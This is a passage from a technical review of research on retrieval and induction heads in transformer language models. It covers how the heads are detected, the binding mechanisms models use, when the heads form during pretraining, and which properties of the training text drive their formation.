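Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of base models with those of variants trained further, including on longer texts and for chat. The correlation between a base model's scores and its variant's was above 0.8. The retrieval heads were therefore already present in the base models, and later training largely preserved them.

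The correlation between families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but the correlation would be low even if the families had equivalent mechanisms. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect head 7 in one model to do the same job as head 7 in another. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting weights would probably also correlate weakly. A more useful similarity is that all the families have a small group of strong copying heads.

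If these heads formed because they improve predictions of ordinary text, damaging them should make those predictions worse. Bayram tested this through rotary position embeddings (RoPE), the method most current models use to represent position. RoPE rotates a head's queries and keys by angles that grow with position, quickly in some dimensions and slowly in others. The slow dimensions are the most useful for comparing distant positions.

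Bayram zeroed the 16 slowest of the 128 dimensions in each of 30 retrieval heads:

| Model | Needle accuracy | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.00 to 0.885 | 0.9% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 to 0.31 | 10% higher |

Both models got worse at predicting text, as they should if the explanation is right. The other model's perplexity rose by 10%, or about 0.095 nats per token, while OLMo's rose by only 0.9%. The 10% rise is substantial, but some of it may come from things the altered dimensions do besides retrieval. OLMo's perplexity before the change was 2.17, which is very low for a model of its size. The test text was probably repetitive or similar to OLMo's training data, so the effect may differ on other text.

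### Different heads for different tokens

A retrieval score averages over many tokens, so it can hide changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion separately to each token a model produced. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads met it at a typical token, but 238 met it at least once.

They compared the active heads with the 20 that had the highest average scores, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The average was 0.35. This sounds low, but even if all 13 active heads were among the top 20, the similarity would be only $13/20=0.65$. With 13 heads active, a value of 0.35 corresponds to an overlap $o$ of

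$$\frac{o}{13+20-o}=0.35\quad\Rightarrow\quad o\approx 8.6$$

So roughly two-thirds of the heads active at a typical token are among the top 20, and the rest come from a much larger pool of heads that are active only occasionally. The active group also changes quickly. The sets of heads active at consecutive tokens had a similarity of 0.28, so by the same calculation, about 6 of 13 heads stay active from one token to the next.

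Lin and colleagues then let the model produce each token, masked the heads that had copied it, and made the model produce the token again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads, on average, from the fixed list. They conclude that the fixed heads cannot replace the active ones. But their method selects heads that have just attended to the correct token, so it is bound to find heads that matter for that token, while masking a fixed list will sometimes remove heads that weren't contributing. The experiment shows that a fixed list misses important heads, but it doesn't establish that each head that contributes only occasionally has a unique function.

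### Finding a match by position, word or pointer

A model that reads about several people and their favourite foods has to keep track of which food goes with which person, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested three ways a model could use these bindings to answer a question.

The positional mechanism finds where the queried item is in the list and returns its partner from the same place. The lexical mechanism uses the word itself, so given "Tim", it finds the food that belongs with Tim. The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to the answer.

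The researchers separated the three with an experiment much like the one in ORION. They ran the model on one list but took the state at the last position from another:

| Place in list | List the model reads | List that supplies the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann: ale | Joe: ale |
| 2 | Joe: jam | Ann: pie |
| 3 | Pete: pie | Pete: jam |
| 4 | Tim: tea | Tim: tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

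If the transferred state means "second place", the model will answer "jam". If it means "Ann", the answer will be "ale", and if it is a pointer to "pie", the answer will be "pie". If the transfer has no effect, the model will still answer "tea".

In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer mainly at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby places in the list, as if the model represented position only roughly. The other two mechanisms were more precise, and the model used one or the other depending on where the answer stood within its group.

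Attention passes information only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can receive information about Tim, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the food marked with his name. The position of "Tim" cannot receive information about the tea, which comes later, so the model needs another way to answer "Who loves tea?". According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, it first uses "tea" to retrieve a pointer to "Tim", and then follows the pointer.

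If a transferred state makes the model answer "pie", the state could contain the word itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers used a second list in which the answer was "cod", a word that did not appear in the list the model was reading. The model did not answer "cod" when they transferred the state from just before the lookup, but it did when they transferred the state from one layer later. The earlier state was therefore not the answer itself, and seems to have been a pointer that matched nothing in the list the model was reading.

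They combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each item $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the items picked out by position, word and pointer. The bell curve $\mathcal N$ spreads the positional signal over nearby items, most widely in the middle of the list, while the other two terms each favour one item. The weights for word and pointer vary with the place in the list. In tests on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, where 1 means identical. Using only position and treating it as exact gave 0.44, worse than giving every item the same probability (0.50).

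How much a model relies on each mechanism depends partly on its architecture. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the transfer experiment on 22 models. The positional mechanism accounted for the most answers in every model that applied the same RoPE in all layers. In every model that handled position differently across layers, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism accounted for the most.

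Tests on small base models from a controlled pretraining experiment confirmed the effect of architecture. One design used RoPE in every layer. Another alternated layers that attend only to nearby text with layers that attend to the whole text, and used RoPE only in the nearby-text layers. In the second design, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was about half as large. A model that alternated the layers but kept RoPE in all of them showed no such drop, so the change came from removing RoPE from the whole-text layers.

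The difference affected what the models could retrieve. The table gives scores for the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens:

| Test | RoPE throughout | RoPE only in nearby-text layers |
|---|---|---|
| Return several values for one key | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| Pick one of four unrelated keys | 97.0 | 88.2 |
| Pick one of four keys that share half their words | 84.6 | 57.4 |

The model that relied less on position was much better at collecting everything relevant but worse at distinguishing between similar items. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this to the shift in mechanism, which is plausible, though the change in architecture could also affect these scores in other ways. Either way, the training text alone does not determine which retrieval mechanism a model relies on.

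### How much of retrieval is word matching?

A question and the passage that answers it usually share some words. Ma and colleagues found that the heads they had identified as retrieval heads relied heavily on this overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, these heads behaved like induction heads. When a word from the question also appeared in the text, they put 9.0% of that word's attention on the tokens right after its occurrences there, compared with 0.4% for other heads. The corresponding heads in Qwen2.5-7B attended to the matching word itself, like the duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 small.

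In a test with repeated random tokens, the 16 selected Llama heads had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the rest, so they clearly tend towards induction. But their average is below the cut-off of 0.3 that Fittschen and colleagues used for the prefix-matching score. If the two scores are comparable, the group probably includes other kinds of heads.

Word matching fails when finding the answer takes several steps. Suppose a text says that A equals 7, B equals A and C equals B, and the question asks which variables equal 7. Matching "7" finds only the first statement. Ma and colleagues tested chains of five statements in texts of 128,000 tokens, using the 16 heads to select 2,048 tokens. The selection never contained all five statements, and Llama answered 35.8% of the questions correctly from it. When the researchers made sure all five were included, Llama answered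 98.8% correctly.

The same model scored 60.8% when given the full text, so it must have some way of following a chain that the 16 heads do not provide when they process the question alone. The detection method also had the model process the question separately from the text. Ma and colleagues then chose heads by how much attention went from the question to the answer. A head that needs information from both the question and the text would score poorly, so the method probably favours heads that match words.

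Their results suggest that the heads find some evidence that shares no token with the question, although they write that the heads miss such evidence. On NoLiMa, a test designed so that the question and the evidence share no words, they again used the heads to select 2,048 tokens. For texts of 32,000 tokens, the model then scored 17.9, compared with 15.5 when given the full text and 0.3 when BM25, a standard method of searching by word overlap, made the selection. A random selection of that size would contain only about a sixteenth of the text, so the heads must have detected some connections of meaning. For texts of 128,000 tokens, the score with the heads' selection fell to 5.5.

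### Different tests find different heads

Studies of retrieval heads do not all measure the same behaviour:

| Test | Where the attention comes from | What the head must attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Original retrieval score | Each token of the answer as the model writes it | The same token in the needle |
| Bayram's main test | The position where the answer begins | Any part of the needle |
| Bayram's copy test | The tokens of the answer | The needle |
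| Query-focused score | The question | The passage that contains the answer |

The query-focused score comes from *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. *DySCO* (2026) defines it as a sum of attention weights:

$$s_h=\sum_{j\in D}\,\sum_{i\in Q}A^{h}_{ij}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D$ is the set in the relevant passage, and $A^{h}_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A head can score well on this measure without copying anything. The top 1% to 2% of heads were better at finding relevant passages in realistic tasks than the heads selected by the original score, though the study that introduced the measure does not fully explain why.

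Bayram compared two tests by listing the same number of top heads from each. The two lists shared about 36% of their heads for Qwen2.5-7B (a Jaccard similarity of 22%) and about 64% for OLMo-2-7B (a Jaccard similarity of 47%). Whether a particular head counts as a retrieval head therefore depends heavily on the test.

Conclusions about the heads as a group can be more stable. Bayram repeated the experiment on the slow RoPE dimensions in half of the listed heads. In Qwen, retrieval almost completely failed with either list, though the lists had little in common. One explanation is that retrieval takes more than one step. The main test measures attention where the answer begins and may favour heads that locate the needle, while the copy test may favour heads that reproduce the rest of it. If so, damage to either step would make the model fail.

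Someone using only Bayram's main test could have wrongly concluded that Mistral-7B has no distinct retrieval heads. The intervention on heads selected with that test lowered accuracy by only 0.205, less than the same intervention on control heads. With heads selected using the copy test, the intervention lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while intervening on control heads had no effect.

### Which findings apply to base models?

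A retrieval mechanism in a chat model might come from fine-tuning, so the strongest evidence about pretraining comes from base models. Several of the more detailed findings come mainly from models with further training:

| Finding | Models | Base models? |
|---|---|---|
| Name-mover circuit | GPT-2 small | Yes |
| Separate stages for request and lookup | 18 models in four families | All but two Falcon models |
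| Small group of copying heads | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 | Yes, and tuned variants |
| Total failure after masking 87 heads | OLMo-2-7B | Apparently, as Bayram does not describe it as tuned |
| Active heads change from token to token | Five models, including Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Binding by position, word and pointer | Nine models, then 22 | Only six small ones, in addition to the 22 |
| Retrieval heads that match words | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | No |

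Base models clearly contain retrieval mechanisms beyond the induction circuit. The heads that match words, and the changes from token to token, probably also come from pretraining, since tuning leaves retrieval scores largely unchanged. But this similarity in scores is for copying needles and may not extend to every use of the heads.

The evidence on binding is more direct but still partial. In the small base model that used RoPE throughout and had trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, Enouen and Galhotra classified 56.6% of answers as lexical, 17.6% as positional and only 1.6% as reflexive (retrieved by a direct pointer). The model had to say which box contained an object, a task that strongly favours the lexical mechanism, so base models may still have direct pointers despite the low reflexive figure. Pretraining alone can evidently produce binding by word and by position, but base models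 haven't been tested for direct pointers on tasks that require them.

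## When during pretraining do they appear?

To find out when a mechanism forms, researchers run the same test on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. They look for the point where the score rises. Olsson and colleagues did this for 34 transformers in 2022 and found that induction heads form abruptly. In models with at least two layers, the heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which for the large models was only 1% to 2% of the way through.

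In-context learning improved in the same window. Before the window, the models' loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Afterwards the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. The loss curve also has a small bump at this point, where the loss briefly falls faster again after slowing down. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

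The researchers compared the model's predictions on the first paragraph of Harry Potter from before and after the change. The predictions differed mostly on repeated text. The model got much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One would expect both changes from a model that has just started to copy.

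They also managed to move the date. In a modified architecture, each head could blend the previous position's key into the current one, in a proportion that it learned:

$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1. The blend supplies the one-token shift that an induction head normally gets from a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Part of the usual delay therefore seems to be the time it takes to learn a two-step circuit.

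### When models start to repeat a list

A high head score doesn't guarantee that the model's predictions have improved. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested the predictions directly. They used Pythia, a family of base models that all trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, in eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In their test text, Mary reads a list of three nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. They measured retrieval as

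$$1-\frac{\text{loss on the noun the second time}}{\text{loss on the noun the first time}}$$

This is 0% if the earlier list doesn't help and approaches 100% as the model becomes certain of the repeated noun.

Retrieval began to rise after about 1 billion tokens and, in the larger models, levelled off at about 4 billion, close to 100%. The two smallest models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, levelled off only after about 20 billion tokens, at around 80%. When the second list contained unrelated nouns, the loss changed by less than 10%, so the improvement came from the earlier nouns and not just from having more preceding text.

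Repeating the list takes slightly more than the simplest form of induction. The token before "notion" is a comma, and earlier commas in the story come before "notion", "movie" and "she". A head that matched only the comma would have three candidates, so the model has to use more of the recent text, such as the noun before the comma.

Early retrieval also depended on meaning. Around the transition, every model retrieved concrete nouns, such as "whisky", better than abstract ones, such as "oneness". By the end of training, this advantage had almost disappeared in all but the two smallest models. The finished induction circuit works on any tokens, but the models apparently needed training beyond the transition before their retrieval became that general.

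### A formula for the date

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would predict when induction heads form. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of English web text and varied two settings: the batch size $B$, which is the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights, and the context size $C$, which is the number of tokens in each text. They plotted the highest prefix-matching score over training, fitted a series of straight lines to the curve and took the first bend as the date. The number of tokens at that point was approximately

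$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

The formula gives the following dates:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 4,700 | 19 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 390 | 0.8 billion |

With a larger batch, induction heads appear after fewer updates but more tokens. Each update is more effective when it draws on more text, but the benefit grows more slowly than the amount of text. In the first three rows, the same English text produces induction heads after 19 million tokens or 410 million, depending on how many texts the model reads at once, so the text alone doesn't determine how many tokens are needed.

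The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the token count is the number of updates times $B$ and $C$, and the prediction also uses $B$ and $C$. But other results also support the formula. Repeating six of the settings with different random starting weights gave nearly the same timing. Model size made no significant difference, and the formula also fitted Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

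For Pythia, the predicted start agrees well with the noun-list results. It falls at about update 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Armeni and colleagues tested the models at updates 256 and 512, or 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens, so they could hardly have placed the start of the rise closer to the prediction. Their two smallest models learned more slowly than the rest, but these are smaller than any model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, and the formula predicts when the heads start to form, not when they are fully developed.

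### Different heads take over

More complex circuits form slightly later. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuit that chooses between two names, such as John and Mary, through Pythia's training. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the chosen name, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models began to give the right name. The date for induction heads is later than the one the formula gives, probably because this study summed scores across all the heads in a task's circuit, while the formula marks the first rise in the best head's score.

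The model kept using the same procedure during training, even as some of the heads carrying it out changed. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model continued to choose the right name. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit contributed at later checkpoints. The contributions stayed fairly constant, and the heads responsible for the last step accounted for more than 70% of the effect.

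Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found a similar turnover among induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. In Xu's test, a random pair of tokens appears once, and then the first of the two appears again. A head passes if it pays the second token of the pair at least 50 times as much attention as it pays other positions on average. The available checkpoints were far apart, so the dates are only rough:

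| Model | Last checkpoint with fewer than three induction heads | First with at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1.1 billion tokens | 6.3 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 23 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | None available | 20 billion |

In Pythia, the attention ratio of the head that ended up strongest rose from 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens to 172 at 6.3 billion, so its rise could have begun close to the point the formula gives. Having three strong heads is also a stricter criterion than the first rise in one.

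Xu compared the heads that passed the test when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. Only about a third of all these heads were in both groups, though the final circuits contained so few heads that gaining or losing one changes the overlap a lot. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1. When Xu disabled groups of heads that no longer passed, those that had turned into duplicate-token heads were still contributing to induction, while those that had come to attend mainly to the first token of the text were not.

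The ability persisted after many of the heads that first provided it had stopped doing so. This turnover is only weak evidence that lookups kept improving predictions on ordinary text throughout training, which would have led other heads to take over. The replacement heads could also have been partly in place already, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

### Retrieval heads after two trillion tokens?

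Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens and then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. If that rise marked when retrieval heads form, they would appear after about 2,000 times as many training tokens as the ability to repeat a list of nouns.

However, the first checkpoint in the study, at 84 billion tokens, already had about 100 of these heads. Whatever happened at 2,014 billion tokens increased the number of heads that passed the test, but the first 100 or so could have formed at any time before the first checkpoint. The study therefore cannot establish Bayram's conclusion that the heads are absent at the start of training and form late. OLMo-2-7B processed 1,024 texts of 4,096 tokens at each update, and for updates of that size the formula predicts that induction heads form at about 1.1 billion tokens. The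 model had trained on nearly 80 times as many tokens by the first checkpoint.

The tests also differ. The noun lists are a few dozen tokens apart, and the model can continue the second list by copying. Bayram hid the passphrases in texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so a model has to connect the question to a distant sentence, which probably takes longer to learn. The longest texts were also twice as long as the ones OLMo-2 had trained on, and attention can behave erratically at distances a model hasn't seen in training.

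The count also depends on the detector. Bayram's main test counts heads that attend to the hidden sentence, whether or not they copy it, so a few hundred heads could have begun to attend to an unusual sentence without helping the model reproduce it. The average size of the query weights fell as the count rose (a correlation of −0.75), which would fit a more general change in the model's attention.

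The strongest reason for doubt is that the released version of OLMo-2-7B has only 87 retrieval heads, close to the count before the rise and far below the count after it. Other runs on the released model found between 81 and 95, so variation in the test is much too small to explain the gap. The checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, and the released model also went through a later stage. That stage might have removed some of the heads, but it would have had to remove more than two-thirds of them. Masking those 87 made retrieval fail completely, so there is no sign of hundreds of others that could do the same job.

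Even while the high count lasted, it dropped to 112 at about 2,900 billion tokens, between checkpoints with 300 to 400. These results come from a single training run, and Bayram notes that the sudden rise may depend on that run's data, optimiser or learning rate. The result suggests that attention can change late in training, but it is poor evidence that retrieval heads first form then.

### Further training on long texts

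Developers often continue pretraining on longer texts so that a model can read more at once. If retrieval heads formed only in response to long texts, they should appear during this stage.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed this phase in Hunyuan-A13B, a model from the Chinese company Tencent with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 13 billion for each token. They trained it on another 200 billion tokens to extend its limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000. Three-quarters of the new data came from documents longer than 32,000 tokens. At each checkpoint, they ranked the model's 1,024 heads by the original retrieval score and compared the top 30 with those at the previous checkpoint:

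| Tokens of additional training | Heads in both top-30 lists |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 billion | 24 |
| 20 to 50 billion | 29 |
| 50 to 100 billion | 28 |
| 100 to 150 billion | 28 |
| 150 to 200 billion | 28 |

Two random lists of 30 would share about one head. After the first 20 billion tokens, the overlap stayed above 93%. The number of retrieval heads grew during this phase, and the scores of the original heads increased. Liang and colleagues conclude that earlier pretraining largely determines which heads retrieve and that training on long texts mainly strengthens them.

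Their figures compare each checkpoint only with the one before it, so the changes could accumulate. Over the five intervals, 6, 1, 2, 2 and 2 heads dropped out of the list and were replaced. If none of them ever returned, as few as 17 of the original 30 would remain in the final list. That would still be far more than expected by chance, but it would be less stability than the table suggests.

The experiment also shows that a test scored only as right or wrong can make learning seem to finish too soon. Hunyuan-A13B's needle-in-a-haystack score was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% from 50 billion, but its perplexity on the correct answer kept falling until about 150 billion. The model was still assigning higher probability to answers it already got right, which did not affect the score.

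Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained their own models from the beginning, so they could control both phases. Their models with 600 million parameters first read 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, and then 8 billion tokens in texts of 262,144. They compared three designs that divided the same attention budget into many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The width is the number of entries in each head's query, key and value vectors. The table gives averages over three training runs:

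| Head width | Retrieval heads after the short texts | After the long texts | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

About 98% of the retrieval heads that the first phase produced were still retrieval heads after the second. These models had read only 100 billion tokens by the end of the first phase, so retrieval heads don't require two trillion. They don't require very long texts either, although Tokui and colleagues had to rescale the attention of the models that had not yet trained on long texts when they tested them. A tenth of the training data resembled the examples developers use for fine-tuning, so ordinary text may not be the only cause of these heads.

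They then repeated the long-text phase with the attention weight matrices frozen, so only other parts of the network, such as the MLPs, could adapt. On a set of retrieval tests, the models with the widest heads still improved by 7.4 points out of 100 and those with heads of width 256 by 4.0, while those with the narrowest heads did not improve. Unfreezing the attention matrices added only about two points in each design. So in the models with wider heads, most of the gain from long texts came without changing the attention matrices learned from short texts.

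### What a date cannot show

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues point out that the bump in the loss may be when a model learns to combine layers in general. That could make induction heads and several other circuits possible at once, and the other circuits might be responsible for some of the gain. The researchers also had only 15 checkpoints for each large model, so changes that looked simultaneous could have been some distance apart in training.

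Correlations across checkpoints are even easier to misread. In the largest Pythia model, progress on the noun lists had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with progress on four standard tests, including one of science questions. But any two scores that rise steadily during training will have a rank correlation close to 1, even if the abilities are unrelated.

The order of events is more useful, because a head that forms after an ability has appeared can't be its original source. Name movers aren't ruled out, since they formed as Pythia learned to choose the right name or just before.

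The dates are much weaker evidence about the role of the text. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn the most frequently useful skills first, which would explain why Pythia models of different sizes acquired the same heads at similar times. But all of these models were trained on the same data, and the dates could also reflect how hard each circuit is to build. The blended keys support this second explanation, because that change to the architecture brought the date forward.

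Differences in the training text may not affect when induction heads begin to form. When Aoyama and colleagues varied how much of the text contained repeated pairs, the heads became stronger or weaker but did not begin to form significantly earlier or later.

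## Which features of the text cause them to form?

In 2022, Chan and colleagues ran an early experiment on which features of the training data matter, using images instead of text. As Aoyama and colleagues describe it, the model saw a series of labeled images and then had to label another image. It could use the labels in the series or labels stored in its weights.

Models made more use of the labels in their context when the data was bursty, which means that similar items appeared in clusters. They also did so when items varied within each class and when the membership of classes changed. These three features made the models worse at storing labels in their weights. Only a Zipfian distribution, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, produced both abilities together. Word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow this distribution.

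Four later studies intervened in the training of language models. They all measured copying or in-context learning, so their results are more direct evidence about induction heads than about retrieval in general.

### Repeated pairs, and how reliable they are

In the windows of 16 tokens or fewer that produced no induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues found that more than 95% contained no repeated pair of tokens. (A high prefix-matching score means little in such a short window. With four tokens to choose from, a head that attends at random averages about 0.25, and by the researchers' calculation it would need at least 0.72 to stand out from chance.)

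Shorter windows also reduce the number of tokens per update, so varying window length alone does not isolate the effect of repetition. The researchers therefore fixed the window and batch size and selected passages of real text so that a chosen share contained at least one repeated pair. When the share was 30%, no induction heads formed. Above 30%, the scores rose faster and ended higher as the share increased. However, passages without repetition may also differ from other text in topic or style, so the selection may have changed those features too.

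For tighter control, they generated text artificially and set two quantities separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is how often a recurring token has the same follower as before. Take the sequence "A B C D E F A B E F". The last four of its ten tokens have occurred before, so the frequency is 0.4. Of those four, A again leads to B and E again leads to F, but B now leads to E instead of C, and nothing follows the final F. The reliability is therefore 2/4, or 0.5. In general,

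$$P_A=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,0),\qquad P_B=\frac{\sum_{b}\max(c(b)-1,0)}{\sum_{w}\max(c(w)-1,0)}$$

where $P_A$ is the frequency, $P_B$ is the reliability, $|s|$ is the length of the passage, $c(w)$ is the number of times token $w$ occurs in it and $c(b)$ is the number of times the adjacent pair $b$ occurs.

To produce the text, the researchers recorded which tokens follow which in English web pages and used these statistics to generate passages of 64 tokens. The first half of each passage contained no repeated tokens, and the second half had the chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, and fitted a formula to the best prefix-matching score in each:

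$$\text{best score}\approx\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln P_A+1.251\ln P_B+2.322)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The predicted score reaches 0.5 when

$$P_B=0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$$

This is the boundary between text that produces strong induction heads and text that doesn't. The rarer the recurring tokens, the more reliable they have to be:

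| Share of tokens that recur | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 16% |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, because the product is 0.09 in both cases. But induction heads formed only during training on the more reliable text. In the other text, a model that copied whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a token would be wrong nine times out of ten. Counting repeated pairs is therefore not enough to predict whether a text will produce induction heads.

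The boundary does not carry over directly to real text. In English web pages cut into passages of 64 tokens, about 17% of tokens recur, with a reliability of only 7%. By the formula, induction heads would need a reliability of about 30% to form at that rate of repetition, or 23% after adjusting for the artificial passages repeating tokens only in their second half. Yet they form in models trained on this text in windows of 64 tokens.

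One likely reason is that the artificial text applied the same reliability to every token. In real text, the same surname may nearly always follow a particular first name, while almost anything can follow "the", and an average doesn't show this difference. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether a uniform rate is a sensible model of natural language. Their grid is good evidence about the direction of each quantity's effect, but it doesn't provide a threshold for real corpora.

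They also trained models on invented languages to see what else matters. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, induction heads formed in every language where the next token depended on the current one, and when both were 0.1, they formed in none. Near the boundary, with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only in the language most like a natural one, which had a Zipfian distribution and groups of words that tend to be followed by similar words, as nouns and verbs are.

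In models trained on languages where the next token did not depend on the current one, prefix-matching scores stayed low even when repetition was frequent and reliable. However, some heads in these models still raised the logit of the right token. The researchers could not explain this, so it is unclear whether induction needs that dependence between tokens or can work through a different attention pattern.

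Corpora differ widely on these measures. For 64-token passages, reliability was 7% in the web pages but 35% in the more varied Pile, which suggests that some kinds of document contribute far more than others.

### Tracing a head back to its training documents

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) searched for the training texts that contributed most to the formation of a particular head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training text counted slightly more.

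Suppose training has reached the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R$. Now give one text $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, the slopes must cancel:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

For a small change, the first term is approximately $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights gives

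$$\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence of the text on any quantity $f$ that depends on the weights is then

$$I(z)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The term $-\nabla L$ is the direction in which the text pushes the weights. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ reduces the push in directions where the loss curves sharply, because even a small movement there would raise the loss on other texts. The product with $\nabla f$ measures how much the remaining push raises $f$.

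Chen, Luo and Pan set $f$ to the amount by which one induction head raises the logits of the right tokens in repeated random sequences. They considered only that head's own weights, so the score leaves out a text's indirect help, such as strengthening a previous-token head. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is not true while a head is forming. The Hessian is so large that they had to approximate it. The scores are therefore estimates, and retraining provides more convincing evidence.

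They retrained four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored the influence of all 1,024,000 texts it trained on between steps 1,000 and 2,000, while the head was forming, and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. In the deletion runs, they blocked the selected texts from changing the weights. In the duplication runs, they inserted extra copies of these texts shortly before the head formed. They compared both with runs that deleted or duplicated the same number of random texts.

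Deleting the influential texts delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random texts made little difference. The same method worked for previous-token heads. Texts chosen for one induction head also affected other induction heads, but their influence scores for most other heads were about ten times lower.

However, the heads eventually reached similar strength in all runs. They even grew noticeably when the researchers blocked a random 95% of the texts during the period of formation. Influential texts from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them into this period. Many texts therefore contribute to the heads' formation, the influential ones more than the rest, and the heads don't depend on a few documents arriving at the right time.

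The highest-ranked texts for the smallest model were extremely repetitive. They included an XML settings file with long, nearly identical codes for different colours, passages of LaTeX (a language for typesetting mathematics), computer code, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". The researchers found this pattern by reading the top examples. They did not remove all the LaTeX or XML and retrain, so they haven't measured how much each format contributes.

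They tested whether the structure of these texts was enough without the original content. A language model extracted about 900 templates from the 2,000 most influential texts and wrote programs to generate new text from the templates. Adding this text to the training data raised all four models' induction scores by 10% to 16% by the end of the period studied. The smallest model's score rose from 0.432 to 0.485.

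In the smallest model, the generated text worked better than real influential text when Chen, Luo and Pan inserted up to 50,000 examples, but worse when they inserted 100,000. They attribute the worse result to the limited number of templates, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying the number.

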